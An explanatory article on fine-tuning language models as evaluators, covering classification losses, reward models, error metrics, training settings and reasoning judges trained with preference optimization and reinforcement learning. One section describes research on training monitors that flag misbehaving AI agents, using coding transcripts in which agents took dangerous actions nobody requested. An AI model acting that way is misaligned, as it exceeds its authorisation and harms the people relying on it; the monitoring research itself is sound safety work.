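# Fine-tuning language models as evaluators: how the recipe differs from fine-tuning for text generation

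## What an evaluator is and how it differs from a generator

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples chosen for one task. Most people know it through chat assistants, which are fine-tuned to write text. Developers also fine-tune language models to judge text, for instance to decide whether a solution is correct or which of two answers is better. Both kinds of fine-tuning can start from the same model and even use the same training code, but they need different data, training signals and tests.

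A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues worked with GPT-2, an OpenAI model with a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the tokens so far, such a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

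P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

To produce text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) until the model tends to give a high probability to the actual next token in a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further, using pairs of an input and the output the developer wants. For a generator, a model used to produce text, that output is a good text, such as an answer written by a person.

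### From a text to a verdict

An evaluator takes a text as input and outputs whether, or how well, the text meets a stated criterion. For example, an evaluator might take a document and an answer based on it, and output a verdict on whether the answer contains a claim that the document does not support. Suppose the document is a leaflet that lists a pharmacy's weekday opening time as nine o'clock, and the answer is that the pharmacy opens at nine every day. This answer is a positive, meaning a text with the property the evaluator is meant to detect. It would still be a positive if the pharmacy did open at nine every day, because the criterion is whether the document supports the answer, not whether the answer is true.

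The fault is common enough to be worth catching. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 made up information in 41% of its outputs on tasks of this kind, such as summarizing a given text. The paper's fine-tuned InstructGPT models still did so in 21%.

There are two usual ways to get a verdict from a network built to output token probabilities. One is to keep the vocabulary, train the model to answer "yes" or "no", and use the probability of "yes" as the score. The other is to replace the final layer with a classification head, a small new output layer that maps the model's last internal state to one score per class. The two methods are closely related. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) initializes the head by copying the rows of the model's output layer for the answer letters A, B, C and so on, so before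 any training the head gives the same result as comparing the letters' scores.

Either way, an evaluator has far fewer possible outputs than a generator. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a generator has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, while the unsupported-claim evaluator has two possible verdicts.

### Kinds of trained evaluator

The unsupported-claim evaluator is a pass/fail grader. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes another, a verifier that takes a school mathematics problem and a candidate solution and outputs the probability that the solution is correct. Guard models similarly check for harmful content, and usually name its category. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, classifies user prompts and model responses against a list of safety categories, and an operator can block whatever it flags.

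A reward model gives a response a single score, with higher scores for better responses, and developers mostly use the scores to train a generator. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on people's rankings of four to nine responses to the same prompt. Training used only the differences between scores, so the zero point was arbitrary, and they later shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

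Pairwise judges don't use a scale. PandaLM (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) takes an instruction and two responses and outputs "1", "2" or "Tie", along with a short reason. This verdict ranks the two responses but doesn't show whether either is good. If both answers about the pharmacy contain unsupported claims, a pairwise judge will still pick one or declare a tie.

### Origins

Reward models came first. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short segments of an agent's behaviour, and a model learned a reward function from their choices. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language models, adding a new final layer to GPT-2 and training it on people's choices among four texts. For writing in a given style, 5,000 comparisons were enough; for summaries, they used 60,000. Answer verifiers followed in 2021. Cobbe and colleagues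 had a generator write 100 solutions to each test problem and kept the one with the highest verifier score, which helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters as a cheap substitute for human graders on their benchmark, *TruthfulQA*, which has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. They trained this "GPT-judge" on about 22,400 answers labelled true or false. They report that it matched human labels 90–96% of the time on model families left out of its training data, but 80% of the time on answers generated with one prompt that drew long responses. Its training data always included all the questions, so these figures measure agreement on new answers, not on new questions.

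By 2023 many researchers graded open-ended text with a prompted judge, a general model (usually GPT-4) that was given the criterion in its prompt but not trained to judge. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) complained in *Prometheus* that users could not control when such a model changed, and that grading 16 models on 1,000 examples could cost over $2,000. Several groups responded with open judges, smaller models that anyone could download and run. PandaLM, released in June 2023, was built by training Meta's LLaMA on 300,000 samples labelled by GPT-3.5. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) fine-tuned judges of up to 33 billion parameters on 100,000 examples with GPT-4's judgments. Auto-J, the 13-billion-parameter judge of *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, could compare two responses or assess one, and wrote a critique in both cases. Prometheus took a user's scoring rubric as part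 of its input and returned a score from 1 to 5. These judges came close to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on test sets built like their training data, but Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) found in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that they were well behind GPT-4 on other tests.

All four judges write their verdicts as text, and Wang and colleagues trained PandaLM the way a generator is trained, with the ordinary next-token objective and no classification head. Some newer evaluators generate no text. One of them, the hosted model Jev, returns a probability for each option that the calling program declares. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, cite an analysis of 2,170 public software projects that use Jev for judging and scoring, filtering content, selecting actions, and choosing which model or tool to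 use.

### Counting an evaluator's errors

An evaluator has few possible outputs, so its mistakes can be counted. Suppose a developer tests the unsupported-claim evaluator on 200 answers. Each answer has a label, which is the reference output for that example. People assigned these labels after checking every claim against the document. Half the answers are labeled positive and half negative.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
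|---|---|---|---|
| Positives (unsupported claim) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Negatives (all claims supported) | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 95 | 105 | 200 |

Recall is the share of positives that the evaluator flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags, here 5 of 100, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are positive, here 90 of 95, or 94.7%. The ten bad answers that the evaluator missed lower recall but not precision, so a user who sees only the flagged answers won't notice them. Precision also depends on how common positives are, and the same evaluator's precision would be well below 94.7% where unsupported claims are rare.

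Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the label, is 185 of 200, or 92.5%. It doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error, and a useless evaluator can score high on it. In the data of Lin and colleagues, a rule that labels every answer false matches the human verdict on 79.6% of the answers from the largest GPT-3 model.

Most evaluators output a score, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as flagged. Raising the threshold can lower recall and the false positive rate but never increase them. Rafe and Das describe a second use of a threshold, in programs that act on a verdict with no person involved. The program accepts the model's top option if its probability reaches the threshold, and otherwise passes the decision to a stronger model or a person.

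AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the scores across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold drops from the highest score to the lowest. The area equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive has a higher score than a randomly drawn negative, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

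Verdicts at a single threshold only narrow the AUROC to a range. The 200 answers in the test above form 10,000 pairs of one positive and one negative. In 90 × 95 = 8,550 pairs, the evaluator flagged only the positive, so the scores are certainly in the right order. In 10 × 5 = 50, it flagged only the negative, so the scores are certainly in the wrong order. In the other 1,400, both answers got the same verdict and the order is unknown, so the AUROC could be anywhere between 0.855 and 0.995. Two evaluators with identical verdicts on this test could therefore give quite different verdicts at another threshold.

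### What the two kinds of training need

A generator can learn from good examples alone. In the first stage of training, Ouyang and colleagues used only demonstrations of the desired answer, for about 13,000 prompts. This works because every training step raises the probability of the token that the writer chose. Since the probabilities add up to one, this lowers the combined probability of the other tokens in the vocabulary, which serve as the wrong alternatives.

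An evaluator has to be trained on both good and bad texts, because if all its examples are positives, it can fit them perfectly by outputting "positive" every time. Someone therefore has to find or make the bad texts. Cobbe and colleagues trained a generator and a verifier on the same roughly 7,500 problems. The generator learned from correct solutions written by people. They then sampled 100 solutions per problem from that generator, labelled each by whether its final answer was right, and trained the verifier on both the correct and incorrect ones, about 750,000 in all. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 deliberately write responses of varying quality, including bad ones. They asked for responses that would deserve each score from 1 to 5 and collected 20,000 for each score.

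Later stages of a generator's training do use bad outputs. In the last stage of the InstructGPT recipe, the generator produced answers of all qualities, and training pushed it towards the higher-scoring ones. But those scores came from the reward model, which had already learned from people's rankings of better and worse answers to 33,000 prompts.

The other difference is how many outputs are right. An article has many good summaries, so a generator's summary may be good even if its wording differs from the reference. An evaluator is meant to match its labels, so if it matches them less well on new examples, it has got worse at its job. After one pass through the data, the fit of Ouyang and colleagues' generator to held-out demonstrations began to worsen, but people's ratings of its answers improved with further passes, and they trained it for 16 passes in total. When they shuffled all the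 comparisons for their reward model into one dataset, a single pass was enough to make the model overfit, that is, fit its training examples at the expense of new ones, and they had to regroup the data to prevent this.

Some criteria have a clearer right verdict than others. It is much easier to settle whether a leaflet mentions Sunday opening hours than which of two answers is better. The people who ranked answers for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the "right" preference for a reward model often depends on who was asked.

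These differences reach most parts of the recipe:

| Part of the recipe | Generator | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted output | A text, with many acceptable versions | A verdict, usually with one right answer |
| Training loss | Every token of the example text counts | The verdict may be the only thing that counts |
| Labels | The good text is itself the target | Each text needs a verdict under a written criterion |
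| Data mix | Good examples can be enough | Good and bad examples, including close calls |
| Use of the output | A reader gets the text | A program or person acts on a score and a threshold |
| Tests | People or other models rate the texts | Error counts against labels, for each class |

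## What the training loss rewards: one verdict or a whole text

Fine-tuning lowers the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the target in each training example. At every step, the training program computes the loss on a batch of examples, along with the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each trainable weight changes. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Generators and evaluators are both trained this way, but different outputs count towards the loss.

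### The generator's loss

For a text of tokens x₁ … xₙ, the generator's loss is the mean negative log-probability of the tokens that count:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens included in the loss, and the sum runs over them. A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Developers usually leave out, or mask, the prompt tokens, because the model won't have to generate them. In common training libraries, each masked position has the label −100, which the loss function skips.

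Suppose the target is "The pharmacy opens at nine on weekdays," which is eight tokens if each word and the full stop is one token. Only "weekdays" distinguishes this answer from an unsupported claim such as "The pharmacy opens at nine on Sundays," but it has one-eighth of the weight, the same as "The". A model that is more likely to write "It opens at 9 am, Monday to Friday" will have a high loss on this example, even though that answer is just as good. The loss measures how well the model predicts one writer's wording, and the facts are only a small part of that.

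### Losses for verdicts, scores and preferences

Single-token training uses the same formula with N = 1. The input holds the document, the answer and a question about the answer, and the verdict is the only unmasked token. Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *VRLLM*, write out this loss for a model whose verdict is a 0 or a 1:

L = −log [exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_v)]

Here z_v is the logit of token v, the raw score that the output layer gives it before the scores become probabilities. The correct label is y, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Their model, which Visa Research built from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, classifies payment records and doesn't judge text, but a pass/fail grader can use the same loss. It needs no new output layer. To get a score, they ignore every token except the two labels:

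s = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁))

If 1 means "contains an unsupported claim" and its logit is 2 higher than that of 0, the score is 0.88.

Other developers leave out the rest of the vocabulary during training as well. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Decision Models*, compute probabilities over the permitted answer letters only, and *Releasing the Inner Jev* does the same. If A is the total probability that the model gives to the permitted labels, the full-vocabulary loss equals the restricted loss plus −log A. That term rewards the model for answering in the right format, whatever the verdict, and is usually tiny for a model that already follows instructions. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, every model put an average of more than 99.4% of its probability on the permitted letters before any training.

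Dai, Pentyala and colleagues (2026), in *Koa-decision*, add new tokens to the vocabulary and use them as labels. A conventional label such as "100" or "book a flight" can take several tokens and may also occur in the input. Their system reserves up to 500 label tokens, and the prompt defines the ones in use, with the assignments shuffled during training. Each token has its own trainable embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The probabilities cover only the label tokens, and the loss mask puts −100 at every position except the verdict, so only the verdict contributes to the loss. In use, the program limits the model to exactly one output token. When they instead asked GPT-4o to reply with a bare number from 0 to 29, 16.67% of its replies contained extra text or more than one token. For inputs with several correct labels, the training target is a distribution that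 spreads probability over all of them.

With a classification head, the probabilities and the loss are:

p = softmax(Wh + b), L = −log p_y

The model's last internal state h is a list of d numbers. W has one row of d weights for each class, b has one number for each class, and softmax converts logits to probabilities as above. This loss has the same form as the restricted single-token loss, but W starts from different values. The existing output layer's rows for "yes" and "no" already reflect what those words mean, as learned in pretraining, while a new head normally starts with random numbers, so its first verdicts are uninformative.

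Some labels are scores, such as a mark from 1 to 5 under a rubric. A head with a single output can learn them by regression, usually with the squared error:

s = w·h + b, L = (s − y)²

With squared error and a label of 4, an output of 3 has a loss of 1 and an output of 1 has a loss of 9. Cross-entropy, the −log p loss used for classes, would treat 3 and 1 as equally wrong. But squared error favours the average. If half the raters give an answer 1 and the other half give it 5, the loss is lowest at 3, a score that nobody gave. A five-class head could report the split by giving 1 and 5 a probability of one half each.

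For pairs, reward models normally use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. The evaluator reads each response separately, along with the prompt, and gives it a score r. The difference between the scores sets the probability that A is the better response:

P(A better than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), L = −log P(preferred better than rejected)

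If the preferred response scores 2 higher than the other, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 lower, the loss is 2.13. A two-label verdict with a logit gap of 2 gives the same figures, because its loss also depends only on the difference between the two numbers. The Bradley–Terry loss is in effect a yes/no cross-entropy whose two logits come from two different texts. Because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, the loss doesn't determine which score separates supported answers from unsupported ones.

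The table assumes an internal state of 4,096 numbers, a common size for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Loss | What goes in | New parameters | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token, existing output layer | One text and a question | None | Probability of each label |
| Single token, new label tokens | One text, a question and the meaning of each label token | 4,096 per label, or 8,192 if embeddings and output layer are separate | Probability of each label |
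| Classification head, two classes | One text | 8,194 | Probability of each class |
| Regression | One text | 4,097 | A number on the scale of the labels |
| Bradley–Terry | Two texts, read separately | 4,096 | A score for each text, meaningful only in comparison |

### How much one label can teach

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a label can add. If a share p of the examples is positive, a label carries on average at most

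H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when the classes are balanced and about 0.29 bits when 5% of the examples are positive. A thousand labels of the second kind hold at most 286 bits, or 36 bytes. For comparison, if a generator gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of one quarter, that single answer carries 400 bits, though many of them concern the wording.

With so little information per example, an evaluator can't learn a subject from its labels, so it must already know most of what it needs. Large models seem to. Chen and colleagues tested models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on choosing between labels that the prompt defines. Before any training for the task, the models had 76–97% of the accuracy they reached after it. Training raised accuracy by 15.8 points for the smallest model and 2.3 for the largest. Dou and colleagues replaced the pretrained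 weights in the main layers of their Llama model with random ones. In an experiment with up to 160 million training records, this model did much worse than the pretrained version.

For a two-label verdict, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap between the logits is s − y, where s is the evaluator's score and y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. A positive with a score of 0.05 gives −0.95, and one with a score of 0.99 gives −0.01. Training therefore automatically concentrates on the examples that the evaluator gets wrong or is unsure about, including those with wrong labels. If someone marks a well-supported answer as a positive and the evaluator correctly gives it a score of 0.05, the derivative for that example is 95 times as large as for the positive that scored 0.99.

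### When the verdict is one token among many

Several of the judges from 2023 write an explanation as well as a verdict. If the explanation has 200 tokens and all of them count, the verdict has 1/201 of the weight in the loss, about 0.5%. Going from a coin flip to near certainty on every verdict would lower the mean loss by only 0.0034. The model could get the same reduction by predicting the words of the explanations very slightly better. A developer who watches only the overall loss could easily miss an evaluator that has learned to write plausible explanations and still guesses the verdict. The loss for the verdict should have its own curve. Multiplying that loss by 200 would give the verdict half the total weight. (Whether reasoning before the verdict makes it more accurate is a separate question.)

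The same thing happens on a larger scale when a developer mixes evaluator training into general instruction training. Martin and Roger (2026) measured the effect in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, a paper on evaluators that watch for harmful requests or misbehaving AI agents. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters to answer "1" or "0" to a stated criterion, and computed the loss only on that answer. The score was the probability of "1" divided by the combined probability of "1" and "0".

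Most of their training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and learns a small correction to them. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two narrow matrices. They used rank 32, so the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 262,000 trainable numbers, 1.6% as many as the original matrix. They applied these corrections to all the attention and feed-forward layers. The batch size was 64, and the learning rate (the size of each step) started at 0.0001 and changed linearly.

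The mixing experiment used 3,000 transcripts of AI agents doing coding tasks. In some of them, the agent also did something dangerous that nobody had asked for, and the evaluator had to say whether each transcript contained such an action. These transcripts were mixed with 200,000 ordinary instructions whose answers averaged 4,000 tokens, so the training data had 3,000 verdict tokens and about 800 million instruction tokens. A shuffled batch of 64 examples would contain about one verdict and 250,000 other tokens that count toward the loss.

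With the shuffled mixture, the models lost much of the benefit they got from training on the 3,000 verdicts alone. When they trained on all the verdicts first and the instructions afterwards, their AUROC on types of agent task not in the training data was comparable to that of models trained on verdicts alone, at all three model sizes. The benefit lasted even though one pass over the 3,000 verdicts takes only 47 steps and the second stage is much longer.

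How much the second stage undoes the first may depend on where the instruction answers come from. Martin and Roger replaced the original dataset's answers, which various GPT models had written, with answers each Qwen3 model wrote itself, to avoid teaching the model a new style at the same time. Training a model on its own answers also changes it little, so the second stage was probably gentler than usual. Training on answers from other models might undo more of the first stage.

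They also tried keeping the shuffled mixture and multiplying the loss on verdicts by 125 in the 8-billion-parameter model, which reduced the damage too. Putting the verdicts first worked much better in the 235-billion-parameter model than in the small one, but they could not afford the full set of comparisons at that size. Averaging the loss within each example before averaging over the batch should help too, because a verdict would then weigh as much as a whole 4,000-token answer.

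The ratio of the verdict part of the loss to the rest matters because changing it changes the direction of the optimizer's step. Multiplying the entire loss by 125 would change almost nothing, since AdamW, the optimizer in this study, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients.

### Does the output layer matter?

Judging by the formulas, a single-token verdict and a classification head should give similar results, and Huang and colleagues tested this directly. For each of four judging datasets, from JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, they trained three evaluators. The first was Vicuna, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, trained to write its judgment as text with its existing output layer. The second was the same model with a new linear head, trained with the same prompt and settings. The third was DeBERTaV3-large, an encoder about 20 times smaller.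 Encoders read a whole text in both directions and aren't built to generate text.

| Test set and measure | Vicuna, writes verdict | Vicuna, new head | DeBERTa | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, accuracy | 82.4% | 82.2% | 81.3% | 84.2% |
| PandaLM, accuracy | 72.4% | 70.9% | 72.3% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J, agreement | 47.6% | 46.8% | 31.7% | 56.9% |
| Prometheus, correlation with reference scores | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

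The two versions of Vicuna are within 1.5 points of each other on all three sets with verdicts. DeBERTa is about as accurate, except on Auto-J's test, where Huang and colleagues suspect that many examples were longer than the 512 tokens it can process. On PandaLM's test, DeBERTa's accuracy was similar, but its F1, which combines precision and recall, was 51.8, against 60.8 for the Vicuna that writes its verdicts. DeBERTa probably did worse on the less common verdicts.

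They also compared the evaluators' outputs with one another. On JudgeLM's test, they treated one evaluator's verdicts as the labels for another, which gave an F1 between 82.7 and 84.5 for any two trained evaluators and about 65 for a trained evaluator and GPT-4. On Prometheus's test, the trained evaluators' scores correlated at 0.95 or more with each other and at about 0.63 with GPT-4's. The trained evaluators had learned to judge much more like each other than like the prompted GPT-4, even though GPT-4 had supplied the training labels for both sets.

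Huang and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned judge is a task-specific classifier, whatever its architecture. This is convincing for tests that resemble the training data, because three quite different networks learned nearly the same verdicts from the same labels. A developer whose tests are of this kind should work on the labels before the output layer. The ability to write text may still help an evaluator, though. Vicuna dates from 2023 and is small and weak by current standards, and a stronger model may have knowledge that DeBERTa lacks.

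Dou and colleagues found a large gap. With a million training records, their 1-billion-parameter Llama detected 35.9% of positives at a fixed false positive rate, against 8.2% for the encoder BERT and 6.5% for an 8-billion-parameter embedding model with a new head. Huang and colleagues' near-tie therefore doesn't hold for every task. But Dou and colleagues warn that their models differed in pretraining, size and training method, so the result doesn't show that encoders are worse in general.

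Newer experiments on the output layer agree with Huang and colleagues. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, a head trained on top of a frozen Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters scored 78.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy and calibration, compared with 79.6 for the untrained model. Training adapters and leaving the output rows unchanged gave 84.9, and training both gave 84.4. The 84.4 is an average of three runs, while the other trained results come from single runs, and the gap between 84.9 and 84.4 is well within the noise. Chen and colleagues also found that training only the output rows for the answer letters recovered almost none of the gain. The useful changes are in how the network represents the text internally, and the output layer can stay as it is.

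Martin and Roger trained a model to give its verdicts as "1" or "0", then asked it for "yes" or "no" instead, and its performance didn't change. Its verdicts were even more consistent between the two formats than the original model's. Evidently the training had taught it more than when to output a particular token.

The exact loss seems to matter little as well. For labels on an ordered scale, Chen and colleagues tried a loss that takes the order into account. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with it reached 75.8% on their validation tasks, within the 75.6–77.3% range of three runs with plain cross-entropy. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, none of the alternative losses for a head on a frozen model clearly improved calibration after the scores were rescaled.

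### Passes, data size and learning rate

Because pretraining has already taught the model most of what it needs, a fairly small set of labels can produce most of the improvement. Chen and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on one-sixteenth of their data and got 88% of the improvement that the full set gave. On harder or noisier tasks, models can keep improving with much more data. On the payment data of Dou and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter model learned faster than a 1-billion-parameter model, and the smaller model needed more than 100 million records to close much of the gap. A 0.1-billion-parameter model stopped improving and then got slightly worse.

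Repeating the same examples is less useful. Chen and colleagues trained on 22,400 examples for either one pass or 2.9 passes. Judging by the gains they report over each version, the extra passes made almost no difference to the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on their development tests and lowered the two larger models' accuracy by about a point. The extra passes also made the evaluators overconfident. On tasks from new sources, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 23.8 points for the 9-billion-parameter model and 18.5 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Models that trained for as many steps on a larger and more varied set, seeing each example once, had gaps of 8 to 12 points. This suggests that repetition caused the overconfidence, although the added data differed in kind as well as in amount.

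Cross-entropy makes overconfidence likely because the evaluator can lower the loss on a training example it already gets right by becoming more certain. Raising the probability of a correct verdict from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. Further passes over the same examples therefore push the evaluator's confidence up, including on new texts where its accuracy doesn't justify it.

Accuracy and calibration may therefore peak at different times. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, the accuracy part of the 31-billion-parameter model's score rose until step 2,400, while the calibration part peaked at step 1,500 and then fell. Both were measured after rescaling the probabilities at each checkpoint to correct for overconfidence. Dai and colleagues stop training when the validation loss no longer improves. This is a sensible default for anyone who uses the probabilities, because a confident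 mistake raises that loss sharply. A developer who needs only the verdicts might gain by training for longer, so accuracy is worth tracking too.

Training a reward model can repeat examples without the developer noticing. Nine ranked responses make 36 pairs, and each response is in eight of them. If the pairs are shuffled into one dataset, a single pass can therefore use the same response for eight updates, which explains why Ouyang and colleagues' reward model overfitted so quickly. They regrouped the data so that all the pairs from one prompt were in the same batch.

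The learning rate needs a search of its own. Martin and Roger found that performance was highly sensitive to it and that the best value depended on the mix of training data. They chose theirs by its results on the agent-transcript test set, which probably makes their figures for training on that task a little optimistic. Other studies that trained adapters settled on quite different values:

| Study | Adapter rank | Learning rate | Batch |
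|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Roger | 32 | 0.0001 | 64 examples |
| Chen and colleagues | 16 | 0.00005 | 16 examples |
| *Releasing the Inner Jev*, larger models | 32 | 0.00002 | 65,536 tokens, including padding |
| Dou and colleagues | 32 | 0.00002 | 32 examples, later 512 |

The rank seems to be the least important of these settings. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, scores stayed between 84.4 and 84.9 for ranks from 16 to 128. Training all the weights can even reduce accuracy. When Chen and colleagues did this with a 27-billion-parameter model, its validation accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 79.3% without training and 81.8% with adapters, though each trained figure comes from one run.

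A batch of 32 long answers gives a generator thousands of tokens to learn from, but it gives a single-token evaluator only 32. If there are ten negatives for every positive, only about three of those 32 are positives, and the gradient depends heavily on which three are in the batch. Dou and colleagues, who trained with three to ten negatives per positive, found that batches of 32 worked well early on but later slowed progress. After about 100 million records, they combined 16 batches into each update. Combining 8 was slightly worse, and combining 80 was worse still, perhaps because the model had too few updates.

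## Training evaluators that reason before the verdict

A single-token evaluator produces its verdict in one pass through the network. If an answer makes six claims about a long document, the evaluator has to find each claim, locate the matching passage and compare the two, all in that pass. An evaluator that writes an analysis first spreads the work over hundreds of passes, one per token, and each new token can build on those before it. An explanation written after the verdict can't help in this way. For the pharmacy answer, an evaluator that reasons first might quote the leaflet's opening hours, note that they apply only to weekdays, and then give its verdict.

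The output is now a long text again, as it is for a generator, but only its last part can be checked against a label. If x is the input, t the reasoning and v the verdict, the probability of a verdict is

P(v | x) = Σ P(t | x) × P(v | x, t)

where the sum runs over every analysis the model could write. No program can compute that sum, so the single-token loss, −log P(correct verdict), is out of reach. People could write a reference analysis for each text, but this is expensive, and many different analyses are equally good. Developers usually let a model write the analyses and use the label to decide which of them to learn from.

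### Imitating explanations that reach the right verdict

The simplest method is to have a model write several judgments of each training text, each with reasoning followed by a verdict. A program discards the judgments with the wrong verdict, and the developer fine-tunes the evaluator on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang et al., 2025) lists this "rejection fine-tuning" among the earlier ways of training a judge. The verdict is still a tiny part of the loss, but this matters less than when the explanation comes after the verdict, because the words before the verdict help determine it.

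Keeping only the judgments with correct verdicts is a weak filter when there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose that, out of 100 judgments, a model works out the right verdict in 60 and guesses in the other 40. Half of the guesses are right, so the filter keeps 80 judgments, and a quarter of those are lucky guesses with unreliable reasoning. If the answer were a number, as in a mathematics problem, almost no guesses would pass. The filter also removes every text that the model never judges correctly, which are the texts it most needs to learn from.

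A stronger model can supply better explanations. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b score answers from 0 to 9, and trained Qwen3 models on its reasoning and scores. They also ran this teacher at lower reasoning effort, keeping only the examples on which it gave the same score as at high effort. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, longer reasoning brought closer agreement with the teacher, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

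| Teacher's effort | Training examples | Judge's mean reasoning length | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 125,000 | 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| Medium | 165,000 | 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| High | 164,000 | 982 tokens | 89.3 |

### Preference training on right and wrong judgments

Filtering throws away the wrong judgments, although they show the model's typical mistakes. Preference training pairs a judgment with the right verdict, w, with one of the same text that has the wrong verdict, l. The usual loss is direct preference optimization (DPO):

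m = β × [log (π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)) − log (π(l | x) / π₀(l | x))]

L = log (1 + exp(−m))

Here π is the probability under the evaluator in training, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant, often about 0.1. Before training, the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the right judgment by 5 and lowers that of the wrong one by 5, then with β = 0.1, m is 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with the change in a judgment's log-probability as its score.

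The pairs go out of date because they contain the mistakes of the model that wrote them, and the evaluator soon makes different ones, so developers collect new pairs and train again. EvalPlanner, the preference-trained judge that Whitehouse and colleagues use for comparison, went through two such rounds.

### Reinforcement learning from the verdict

Reinforcement learning samples new judgments at every step. The current evaluator writes a group of judgments of the same text, a program rewards those whose verdict matches the label, and the update makes the better ones more likely. Most of the work on judges uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each reward with the rest of its group. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, write the advantage of judgment i as

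Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + η)

where rᵢ is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and η is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the evaluator writes eight judgments of the pharmacy answer, whose label is "unsupported". A right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

| Judgments | Reasoning | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | The leaflet gives weekday hours only | Unsupported | 1 | +0.58 |
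| 6 | The leaflet gives the opening time as ten | Unsupported | 1 | +0.58 |
| 7–8 | Both texts have nine o'clock, so they agree | Supported | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so a right judgment has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = 0.58 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.73. The update raises or lowers the log-probability of every token in a judgment in proportion to its advantage. GRPO also limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Rarer outcomes have advantages of larger magnitude. If only one of the eight judgments had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65.

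If all eight verdicts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The evaluator then learns nothing from the group, though the eight judgments took as much computation to generate as any others. If the evaluator is right with probability p on a text, the chance of such a group is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is under 1% at p = 0.5 but 43% at 0.9 and 66% at 0.95. As the evaluator improves, more of the computation is wasted unless the developer finds harder texts.

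Two studies each compare reinforcement learning with another method on the same training data. Whitehouse and colleagues trained Llama models on the 22,000 response pairs used for EvalPlanner, and Chen, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on JudgeLM's 100,000 examples.

| Study and model size | Alternative method | Test | Alternative | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *J1*, 8 billion | DPO | PPE, accuracy | 54.1% | 59.8% |
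| *J1*, 70 billion | DPO | PPE, accuracy | 67.9% | 69.6% |
| *JudgeLRM*, 3 billion | Supervised fine-tuning | PandaLM, agreement with people | 70.6% | 77.7% |
| *JudgeLRM*, 7 billion | Supervised fine-tuning | PandaLM, agreement with people | 73.6% | 78.3% |

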